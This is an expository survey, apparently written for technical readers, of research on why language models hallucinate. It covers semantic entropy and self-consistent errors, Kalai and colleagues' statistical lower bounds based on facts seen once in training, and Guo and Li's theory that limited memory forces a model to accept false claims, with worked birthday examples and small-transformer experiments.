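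If all five samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If three are Canberra, one is Sydney and one is Melbourne, it is about 1.4 bits, and if all five differ, it reaches its maximum of 2.3 bits. The three birthdays would give 1.6 bits, the maximum for three samples. Samples are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase the same correct answer in many ways. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that these paraphrases would raise an entropy computed from tokens even though the answer is reliable.

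Semantic entropy works well for detecting wrong answers that change between samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it with four models on trivia and science questions. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on these changing wrong answers.

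### False answers that do not vary

Tan and colleagues also collected "self-consistent errors". For each wrong greedy answer, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and kept the case if all 16 meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, about as well as guessing or worse. Scores below 0.5 make sense because these wrong answers were selected for not varying, while right answers sometimes vary. The average probability of the answer's tokens did only a little better, scoring between 0.46 and 0.63.

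Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They tested Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. If the pattern holds for newer models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Semantic entropy is also weak at detecting popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Wrong answers had an average entropy of 0.115 and right ones 0.060, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.58. A model trained on text that repeats a misconception can give it with high probability, in which case the samples agree and entropy is low.

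*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that higher temperatures generally reduce the proportion of questions for which all samples have the same meaning. This did not consistently improve detection of false answers, because some of the extra variation was unrelated to whether the answer was false.

*HACK* (2025) examines hallucinations about facts that, by the researchers' criteria, the model knows. Between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that existing methods had limited effect in reducing such high-certainty hallucinations.

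A model can contain the right answer even when its top answer is wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines cases where a model names the wrong birthplace although researchers can read the right one from its internal computations. In these cases, the model gives another city a higher probability at the first token of the answer.

Althoubi (2026, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*) cites Ding's (2026) report that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Althoubi advises caution because the figure comes from runs that students on a graduate course submitted without recording the exact model version.

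Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Althoubi tested whether this makes their errors more consistent. He sampled eight answers to each problem from two Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights, and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered both models and five sets of problems. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, the chance rose from 65% to 77%. It would be 33% if the three wrong options were equally likely.

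Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so this result is not a reason to turn it off. But when a model reasons first, agreement between samples is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, which also matters for voting. Althoubi's problems were in mathematics or had multiple-choice answers, so the result may not hold for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

### When one wrong token commits the rest

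Sampling errors can do more damage in a long answer than in a short one, because a wrong token stays in the text and affects every token after it. The model can still write a correction, but only if a correction is probable enough after the mistake.

Suppose a model is writing about an ornithologist, and its first claim gives his profession. It writes "ornithologist" with probability 90% and "footballer" with probability 10%. Five more claims follow, each of which is false 5% of the time after "ornithologist" and 95% of the time after "footballer". With these invented numbers, the expected number of false claims is

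0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × (1 + 4.75) = 0.225 + 0.575 = 0.8

The 10% of answers that start with "footballer" contain 72% of the false claims. Greedy decoding would not choose that word here, and it would leave 0.25 false claims per answer if the later error rates stayed the same. But if "footballer" were the more probable word, greedy decoding would start every answer with it. This may be how Kim and colleagues got the false biography of the ornithologist Novaes at temperature zero.

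If the subject of the model's answer doesn't match the subject of the retrieved documents, their correction procedure discards the whole answer and starts again instead of repairing one claim at a time. When it rewrites a sentence, it withholds the original from the model so that the model won't repeat the error. Kim and colleagues also report that dependencies between false claims mostly extend only to directly connected claims, so an early mistake doesn't necessarily lead to errors throughout the text.

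Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing" separately from random decoding among the causes that earlier researchers proposed. *Hallucinations in LLMs* makes the same point by reasoning from how decoding works, but has no experiment showing how many false claims arise this way. *On the Tip of the Tongue* gives a reason to doubt that the first token accounts for every error. The researchers altered the model's internal computations so that it produced the right first token, then let it finish the answer. Some errors remained, and they found that recovering the right first token and producing the right answer were "different events".

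Roig's experiment provides clearer evidence that earlier text can trap a model, although he measured endless output rather than falsehood. With documents of 128,000 tokens or more, some models repeated themselves or wrote until they reached the length limit. This happened up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at temperature 1. If the most probable continuation of a repeated passage is another repetition, greedy decoding will keep repeating it, whereas a random draw can break the loop.

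## Why does training on true text still give probability to false statements?

Suppose every statement in a language model's training text is true. A model that only repeated passages from that text would never hallucinate, and neither would one that answered "I don't know" to everything. But training rewards a model for predicting new text from the same source, and both would do that badly. New text contains true statements that the training text lacked, and a model that gives one of them zero probability incurs an infinite penalty. It therefore has to give some probability to statements it was not trained on. If it can't tell which of these statements are true, most of that probability goes to false ones.

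Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates. Their example is a sentence reporting that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard trained on such sentences should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program makes up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all will be false, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

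In an invented world of 1,000 people, every text is one true sentence giving one person's birthday. All 1,000 sentences are equally common, but the training text includes only 800 of them. The best available model gives each of those 800 sentences a probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 200 × 365 = 73,000 sentences that might be true of the other 200 people. When the model writes, it picks one of those 200 people 20% of the time and gets the date wrong in 364 out of 365 of those cases, so about 19.9% of its output is false.

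### The Is-It-Valid test

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues generalized the argument by comparing writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. They divided all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The training text never comes from E, and the hallucination rate is the total probability that the model gives to E.

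The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as a judge by means of a threshold. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

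hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold, and the share of real text that does.

The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. One is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the hallucination rate as to the judge's classification error.

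Now suppose the judge rejects valid texts, and let b be the share of real text that lies at or below the threshold. Valid texts are half of the test, so these rejections add b/2 to the classification error. By the definition of δ, at least b − δ of the model's output also lies at or below the threshold. Valid texts in this range make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are only |V| valid texts and each one here has a probability of at most 1/|E|. At least b − δ − |V|/|E| of the output must therefore be false. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

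In the invented world, V has 1,000 sentences and E has 364,000. The model gives each of the 800 sentences from its training text a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold of 1/364,000, so it classifies them as valid. It gives every sentence about the other 200 people a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold, so it classifies them all as errors. Its only mistakes are therefore the 200 valid sentences about those people, which make up 10% of the test. With δ = 0, the hallucination rate must be at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%, close to the actual 19.9%.

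### When the test is hard

The classification error depends on the kind of statement the model has to classify. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, so a good model rarely accepts a misspelled word. No pattern connects a person to a birthday, so the model can do no better than chance on dates absent from the training text.

Sometimes a pattern exists but the model is badly suited to it. Kalai and colleagues give the miscounting of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an example, because a model receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. Older models that predicted each word from only the previous two could not reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in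 "out of". If the two beginnings are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", such a model is wrong at least half the time.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. When the model responds to prompts, the term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A single yes-or-no question in the collection raises it to at least 1 and makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem, without this term or δ, for multiple-choice questions with one right answer.

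### Why training keeps δ small

Suppose 80% of real text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does, so δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by about 1.7, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would raise the model's share to 80%. By the formula for KL divergence, this would lower the average training penalty by about 0.04 bits per text. In general, Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the penalty changes as this kind of rescaling begins. If δ is not zero, some rescaling lowers the penalty, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that training finds such improvements.

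A small δ is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and Vempala use a stronger form, in which the statements that a model gives probability z should have an average probability of z in real text. The model in the invented world is perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though it gives probability to many false sentences. It gives 1/365,000 to each of 73,000 sentences. Of these, 200 are true and occur with probability 1/1,000 each, while the other 72,800 are false and never occur, so the average probability in real text is also exactly 1/365,000.

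Calibration does not require much knowledge either. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, much as a forecaster can be calibrated by predicting the annual average chance of rain every day.

Kalai and Vempala apply their calibration condition to pieces of information instead of tokens because a model can be calibrated on tokens and still write gibberish, which contains few statements anyone could mistake for facts. Old bigram models did this.

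### What it costs to hallucinate less

The model in the invented world could hallucinate less by giving less probability to sentences about the 200 missing people. This would make it a worse predictor, because 20% of new text is about them.

| Probability given to sentences about the 200 missing people | False output | δ | Extra training penalty per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
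| 5% | 5.0% | 0.15 | 0.20 bits |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.19 | 0.62 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | infinite |

Pretraining favors the first row of the table because it has the lowest penalty. Developers then train the model on other objectives, which can move it to a lower row. Kalai and Vempala reprint a result from OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The base model was well calibrated, and the later one was less so. The theory leads us to expect this, although the test measured calibration on answers labelled A to D, not on free text.

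Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models trained to be helpful and truthful "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here refers to how closely a model's output matches the frequencies of its training text. If a model gives a birthday only when it knows it, and otherwise says that it doesn't know, its output matches that text less well, but users can trust its answers more.

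### Facts seen once

In the invented world, we know that 20% of the text is about people missing from the training data. For real text, we have to estimate this share from the training data alone. Alan Turing devised a way to do this, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next bird has a 12% chance of belonging to a new species. To see why, suppose we pick one of the 100 birds at random and treat it as the next bird after the other 99. Its species is new only if it appears exactly once in the full list, which happens 12% of the time.

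The same estimate works for facts. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, with 20 million people's birthdays mentioned once each and 2 million people's mentioned 40 times each. Kalai and colleagues divide the number of facts seen once by the number of training examples, which gives 20%. (Dividing by the number of people would give 91%.) About 20% of new mentions from the same source will concern somebody whose birthday was not in the training text. A calibrated model will mention such people about that often, and it will nearly always give a wrong date for them.

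For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has a single right answer, chosen at random from a fixed set and independently of every other answer. "I don't know" also counts as valid. For birthdays, with probability at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and the 364 for the wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that hardly does worse than this minimum when N is large. It memorizes every birthday in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else.

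With s = 20% and δ = 0, their formulas give these limits:

| Training examples about birthdays | Minimum for any calibrated model | Maximum for the memorizing model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of all birthday facts. This is a fair approximation for very large training sets, but the theorem guarantees much less for small ones.

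All of the memorizing model's errors concern facts that appear nowhere in the training text. It gets the facts seen once right, though the summary could suggest otherwise. The number of facts seen once is used only to estimate how many errors to expect. A real model may also forget facts it saw once, which would add to the errors counted here.

A birthday missing from the training text has no effect on training, so the proof can treat it as chosen at random after training has ended. Suppose the trained judge accepts a third of the 365 possible dates for a person whose birthday is missing. It then rejects the true date with probability two thirds and accepts a random wrong one with probability one third, so it is wrong half the time on average. The same is true for any other fraction. The main inequality doubles this error rate, so the missing share of the text counts in full towards the hallucination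 rate.

A model can still give false answers when its training text includes "I don't know" as a response. In this setup, each question has a fixed chance of receiving that response in the text, whether or not the model has learned the answer. A model that reproduces this pattern will produce "I don't know" as often as the writers did, but not necessarily for the birthdays it hasn't learned.

### What the theorem leaves open

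The result concerns base models, before any further training. Kalai and Vempala write that it "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does well-formed sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality still holds for this system, but its δ is large. (Other researchers have tried to prove inevitability from the theory of computation, which is a different argument.)

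The theorem also doesn't cover some kinds of false output. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes about systematic facts, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, because it can learn the rule. They say much the same about summaries of a supplied document, where a program can in principle check each statement against the source and remove the false ones.

Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though the bound for these should be close to zero. Publications usually appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and catalogues, so few references should be seen only once. The invented references don't contradict a lower bound, but the once-seen share fails to explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a cause, which requires a separate theory of memory. In their 2026 paper,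 Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Greedy decoding can remove the guaranteed minimum error rate without making the answers more accurate. Suppose users of the invented model ask for all 1,000 birthdays equally often, and the program always returns the most probable date. It still gets nearly all of the 200 missing people wrong, which is 19.9% of the questions. But each answer it gives now has probability 1, so all of its answers lie above the threshold, while only about 80% of the true birthdays do. This raises δ to about 0.2 and lowers the guaranteed minimum to roughly zero.

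### Objections and replies

Kalai and Vempala give three reasons to expect that some facts worth asking about appear only once in training text, even though the web is so large. Developers deliberately remove duplicates from the text. Unremarkable facts, such as those in the minutes of public meetings, may be recorded in only one place. And in many kinds of data, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. These are good reasons to expect the share of such facts to be above zero, but they don't establish how large it is. Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that half of all posts about people's lunches might occur only once is hypothetical, and their 20% figure for birthdays is also only an example.

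A second objection is that hallucinations come from snowballing, in which an early error can lead to more errors as a program writes one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues answer that the bound applies to any distribution over whole texts, however the program produces them. Snowballing may well cause errors, but they would be in addition to those the theorem covers.

The assumptions about prompts are harder to defend. Kalai and colleagues treat the training text as a set of ideal dialogues whose questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. They call this unrealistic but say that error rates may be higher when the assumption fails. That is plausible if users ask about unusual things, but if they ask about celebrities more often than the training text mentions them, the error rate could be lower than the theorem implies.

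Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The 2025 framework largely avoids this problem because V can include valid texts that never occur in the training distribution. But enlarging V weakens the bound because it increases |V|/|E|.

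Das and Srivastava also note that one version of the 2024 bound becomes vacuous when the training set is large. In a world with K facts and U unseen statements, this happens after more than about U/K training examples, or roughly 360 sentences in the invented world. This might suggest that hallucination disappears with enough data. Kalai and Vempala had avoided that conclusion by assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in real text.

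Even with that assumption, the 2024 result is of little use for birthdays. Kalai and Vempala's simplest formula subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, that is 82 percentage points, and subtracting it from 20% gives a negative bound. The formula suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and why. The 2025 version subtracts only 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, for the same purpose.

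Das and Srivastava remove the dependence on the size of the training set without the extra assumption. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that are not in its training data. Calibration implies innovation when enough facts are missing. Innovation implies hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, so giving up calibration is not enough to stop hallucination. In the table above, the model that gives 1% to the missing people is badly calibrated, but it still innovates and hallucinates. Only the model in the last row, which just repeats its training sentences, avoids hallucination.

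This result also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. That is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but wrong for arithmetic, since a model that has learned to add can write a correct sum that appeared nowhere in its training text. Kalai and Vempala also give a version of their bound that relaxes the assumption somewhat to allow for facts that exclude each other. For example, one person can't eat lunch in a thousand places on the same day. Neither paper gives a reason to expect errors at the full rate on facts that a model can partly infer.

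### The 2026 version

Nature published the revised version of the 2025 paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The main inequality and the bound for arbitrary facts are unchanged apart from their numbering, and the supplement proves that bound in essentially the same way. The new title reflects a greater emphasis on evaluation, and Kalai and colleagues add experiments on scoring rules that reward guessing. They leave out the passage about the database and the calculator but still describe hallucination as an unintended result of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency".

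They also cite a study by Miao and Kearns in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which they say largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

The paper opens with a new example from November 2025, when GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek were asked what "PGGB" stands for and gave three different wrong answers. Developers had trained all three systems well beyond the base stage, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It may explain where such guesses come from, but not why later training failed to remove them.

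### No clean original

The theorem assumes that the training text is entirely true, so the model's false statements don't come from noise in the data. In the invented world, the model also learned as much as anyone could from the 800 sentences it was given. A decoder that perfectly recovered this model's distribution would recover both wrong and right dates, with the probability that training gave each date.

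A decoder also has no damaged copy of the missing dates to repair. In the proof, someone can pick a missing birthday after training has ended, so the model's weights contain zero bits of information about it. By the data-processing inequality, the output of any procedure that uses only the weights, or any number of answers computed from them, also contains zero bits about that birthday.

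## Does limited memory make a model accept false claims?

A model with too little memory to store every fact exactly can still recognize every fact, but only if it also accepts some false claims. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves the minimum share of false claims such a model must accept for a given amount of memory. In the invented world of 1,000 birthdays, the errors concerned people missing from the training text. Guo and Li rule out that cause by assuming that the model sees every true fact during training, so any errors come from too little memory.

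### The memory test

Guo and Li start with a fixed collection of plausible claims. A random subset are facts, and the rest count as false. The model trains on labelled examples of both kinds. It must then give any claim a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the claim is a fact. Computer scientists call this task membership testing.

For example, with a billion people and 365 possible birthdays each, there are 365 billion possible claims. The training text gives the birthdays of one million of these people. Every claim about anyone else counts as false, so the model should reject all 365 dates for a person whose birthday isn't in the text. This task is easier than answering questions about the real world, because the model never has to guess a fact it hasn't seen.

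Memory here means the mutual information between the trained weights and the set of facts. It can be much smaller than the size of the weights on disk, because the weights also hold grammar, reasoning patterns and everything else the model learned.

Writing out the million facts exactly would take about 20 bits per fact. If a model has only 10 bits per fact, it could forget about half of the facts, become less sure of all of them, or accept some false claims. Guo and Li observe that earlier accounts of hallucination as lossy compression explain why models make errors, but not why so many of those errors are confident falsehoods instead of gaps.

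### Bloom filters

Since 1970, when Burton Bloom invented what is now called the Bloom filter, programmers have used memories that accept some false items. His example was a program that hyphenates words. Simple rules cover 90% of a 500,000-word dictionary, and the other 50,000 words need a slow lookup on disk. The program can save time if it can quickly check whether a word is one of these exceptions.

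A Bloom filter does this with a row of bits that all start at 0. Several fixed formulas, called hash functions, turn each exceptional word into a few positions in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a word later, the program computes that word's positions. If any bit there is 0, the word is not an exception. If they are all 1, the word is probably an exception, but other words may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses an exception, though it sometimes mistakes an ordinary word for one. In Bloom's program, this mistake causes only an unnecessary lookup.

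The filter is small because it doesn't store the words themselves. When there are very many possible words, a filter that accepts every stored word and at most a fraction ε of all others needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per stored word. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 6.6 bits per word, however long the words are. Bloom's design uses about 44% more than the minimum.

### How many bits a fact needs

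We can see where the minimum comes from by imagining a long numbered list of random rules. Each rule accepts each claim with probability 1/1,024, independently of the others. A given rule accepts all n facts with probability (1/1,024)ⁿ, so we would have to search through about 1,024ⁿ rules to find one that does. Recording its number takes about 10n bits, or 10 bits per fact. This rule also accepts about one in 1,024 of the other claims, because we ignored them during the search.

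The same method works for rules that give scores. Suppose each rule draws the score of every claim at random from a distribution N. We want a rule under which the scores of the facts follow a different distribution, F. The chance that a random rule does this for n facts is about 2 to the power of −n × KL(F‖N), so recording the number of a suitable rule takes about KL(F‖N) bits per fact. Guo and Li prove that no method can do better:

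bits needed per fact = the smallest KL(F‖N) that meets the error limits

Here F is the distribution of scores given to facts and N is the distribution given to non-facts. The result holds in the limit where there are many facts but they make up a vanishing share of all claims.

A counting argument gives the fewest claims a model can accept if it accepts every fact and has 10 bits of memory per fact. Before we look at the memory, a fact could be any of the 365 billion claims. Afterwards, we know it is one of the claims the model accepts. If the model accepts 1/1,024 of all claims, the memory has supplied about 10 bits about each fact. Accepting fewer claims would take more bits, so the model must accept at least 356 million claims, of which one million are true.

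### One score for facts and some falsehoods

The theorem allows different ways of measuring error. Guo and Li mainly use log-loss, which resembles the penalty in language model training. A fact with score x incurs a penalty of −ln x, and a non-fact with the same score incurs −ln(1 − x). At a score of 0.9, for example, the penalty is 0.11 for a fact and 2.3 for a non-fact.

Under this penalty there is exactly one best way to use a limited memory. Every fact gets the same high score x\*. A fraction q\* of the non-facts get the same score x\*, and all other non-facts get 0. The fraction depends only on the memory:

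bits per fact = log₂(1/q\*)

With 10 bits per fact, q\* is 1/1,024. The model could score the facts at 0.9 or 0.99. The higher score would reduce the penalty on facts and increase the penalty on non-facts, but in both cases one non-fact in 1,024 would share the facts' score.

The best model gives each non-fact either a score it also gives to facts or a score of 0. A non-fact saves memory only if it shares a score with the facts, because KL(F‖N) depends on how common the facts' scores are among non-facts. A middling score such as 0.5 would save no memory and would add more to the penalty than a score of 0.

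One in 1,024 may seem a small error rate, but each person has 364 false birthdays. If the model accepts each of them independently with probability 1/1,024, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1,023/1,024)³⁶⁴ ≈ 30%

### Why a threshold doesn't remove the errors

In the best model under log-loss, accepting only claims that score above some threshold cannot remove these errors without also rejecting the facts. If the facts all score 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 accepts them along with every falsehood that also scores 0.9, while a threshold of 0.95 rejects everything. Any other procedure that uses only the score has the same problem.

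Guo and Li also prove a limit for any method that ends in a yes or a no, such as a threshold on the model's probabilities or a chain of checks that ends in a single score. If the method draws only on the model's memory, it cannot achieve a better tradeoff between missed facts and accepted falsehoods than the best one possible with that memory, however well or badly the model uses it.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, put this limit into a simple formula. (Anxin Guo is an author of both papers.) Let α be the share of facts that the model accepts, β the share of non-facts it accepts, and R the information per fact in its scores. Then, when facts are rare,

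β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α))/α)

where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) is the uncertainty about whether the model accepts a given fact. The formula measures information in nats, and 10 bits are 6.93 nats. With that much information per fact, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of facts accepted | Smallest possible share of non-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,160 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 |
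| 75% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million |

Forgetting is therefore a very effective way to avoid false claims. A model that keeps only half of the facts can use 20 bits for each, which by itself would reduce the error rate to about one in a million. Being free to choose which half to keep accounts for the remaining factor of four. In the birthday example, 10 million bits are enough to list just under half of the facts exactly and accept nothing else.

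Guo and Li conclude that the best strategy under limited memory is to hallucinate instead of forgetting or abstaining. But this holds for log-loss, which heavily penalizes a low score for any fact and gives an infinite penalty for a score of 0. If a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no", forgetting can be the better use of the same memory.

But the developer has to make this choice during training. Once a model has the single shared score, randomly rejecting half of the claims it accepts leaves it accepting 50% of the facts and one in 2,048 of the non-facts. A memory organized from the start to keep half of the facts could accept only one in 4.2 million non-facts.

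Guo and Li also show that, unless the model rejects everything, removing all false acceptances takes memory per fact that grows without limit as the collection of claims grows. This growth is slow, however. In the birthday example, an exact list takes 20 bits per fact, and a thousand times as many strangers would add only 10 more.

### Experiments with strings and book numbers

Guo and Li first tested the theory by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each training step used all of these strings as facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, or adjustable numbers.

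The networks stored only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. No network can go below that minimum, apart from errors of measurement. These networks held about 2 bits per parameter, in line with earlier work on random data. Their scores also had roughly the predicted shape, with some non-facts always scoring as high as the facts, but the scores spread out when the training gave facts a low weight.

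These networks had much less memory per fact than the 10 bits in our example. In one run that weighted facts and non-facts equally, the network stored 1.8 bits per fact. At the losses the network reached, the theory predicts that about 33% of non-facts would share the facts' score. When Guo and Li gave the facts four times as much weight, the stored information fell to 1.6 bits per fact and the predicted share rose to 40%. They therefore advise developers to emphasize rejecting false claims during training.

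The theorem assumes that facts are rare, so Guo and Li also varied the share of strings that were facts. With equal weights, the excess over the minimum was 12% when facts made up 3% of the strings and 40% when they made up 30%. The same appendix gives the share in the main experiment as 0.3%. This doesn't fit a universe of all 15-letter strings, in which 15,145 strings would be a far smaller share.

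A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained a small number of added ones, a technique called LoRA. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs from the Open Library catalogue. Each false ISBN had a genuine four-digit prefix, eight random digits and a correct check digit, so the model could not use the check digit to tell that it was false.

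In all twelve runs, the stored information was 14% to 22% above the minimum. Real ISBNs gave about the same excess as random numbers, and pretraining mainly sped up learning. This suggests that knowing what ISBNs generally look like doesn't help much in remembering which ones were on a list. A model that had already memorized many real ISBNs might do better.

The number of trainable parameters was a poor measure of memory. The added weights held about 0.17 bits per parameter in the larger setting and 0.27 in the smaller one, roughly a tenth of what the small transformers held per parameter. In one ISBN run, the added weights held 3.44 bits per fact. Even if that memory were used perfectly, about 9% of false ISBNs would get the same score as the real ones.

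These experiments show that ordinary training can come close to the best use of memory on the task in the theorem. They are weaker evidence about hallucination in general, because Guo and Li trained the models to judge labelled claims and did not ask them questions.

### Rules compete with facts for memory

Large language models can run short of memory for birthdays despite having billions of parameters because, Guo and Li argue, they store rules as well as facts. A model tends to learn rules of grammar before a stranger's birthday, since the rules help to predict almost every sentence and the birthday helps to predict very few. Methods that discourage memorization, such as weight decay, can further reduce the memory available for arbitrary facts.

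Xu and colleagues divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

total = rules + arbitrary facts + a record of which examples were in the training data

The third part is of no use for answering questions about the world. If a model accepts every arbitrary fact, and facts are rare among the claims, the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

β ≥ 2^(−(total − rules − record)/number of arbitrary facts)

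with all information in bits. Suppose a model can retain 10 million bits and has to recognize one million arbitrary facts. If it used everything for facts, it would have to accept at least one non-fact in 1,024. If the rules take 2 million bits, 8 bits per fact remain and the minimum rises to one in 256. If the record of training examples takes another million, it rises to one in 128. Each bit lost per fact doubles the minimum.

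The formula doesn't show how much memory rules actually take. Learning which of 1,024 equally likely rules is correct takes only 10 bits, which is negligible compared with the memory needed for a million facts. A rule can also save memory because the model no longer has to store each fact that follows from it.

To test the competition, Xu and colleagues trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on invented data resembling family trees. Each arbitrary fact linked two entities by a relation, and rules produced further facts from pairs of these. Xu and colleagues compare this to inferring that Carol is Alice's grandmother because Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol. The training data always contained every arbitrary fact, 24,704 in the main experiments.

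They then counted the false completions of arbitrary facts to which a model assigned at least as high a probability as it did to the least probable true fact. With the amount of training data fixed, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally made more of these errors than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. Small and medium-sized models generally did best with an intermediate proportion of rule-derived facts in the training data. Larger models were less sensitive to both the number of rules and the proportion of rule-derived facts.

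The theory predicts this result, but the counting method allows another explanation. The least probable true fact could be one that follows from a rule. If a model applies a single rule badly, the threshold drops and more false claims pass, even if the model remembers arbitrary facts as well as before. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and note that they did not directly measure how much memory each part used.

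Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study when one network can both learn a rule and memorize facts that don't follow it. English speakers do both with verbs. They can form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but they have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". In the paper's mathematical model, most training examples have labels that follow a hidden rule, and the rest have random labels. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. The network has to apply the rule to new examples and also reproduce the random labels.

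Farné and colleagues find that a network with enough spare capacity can both learn a rule and memorize random labels. Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, can improve the network's use of the rule but make it forget the random labels. In experiments with small photographs, this trade-off remained for methods that use a fixed set of features, but deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided it. So rules and facts don't always compete in practice. However, the experiments measured whether a network recalled the labels it had seen and did not test whether it accepted false ones.

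### Are facts and false claims really random?

The theorem treats the facts as a random subset of all claims, but birthdays have more structure because each person has exactly one. A data structure that uses this can store the birthdays of the million people in about 8.5 bits per person, without storing their names. It always returns the right date for these people, but for anyone else it returns an arbitrary date and gives no sign that the person is unknown.

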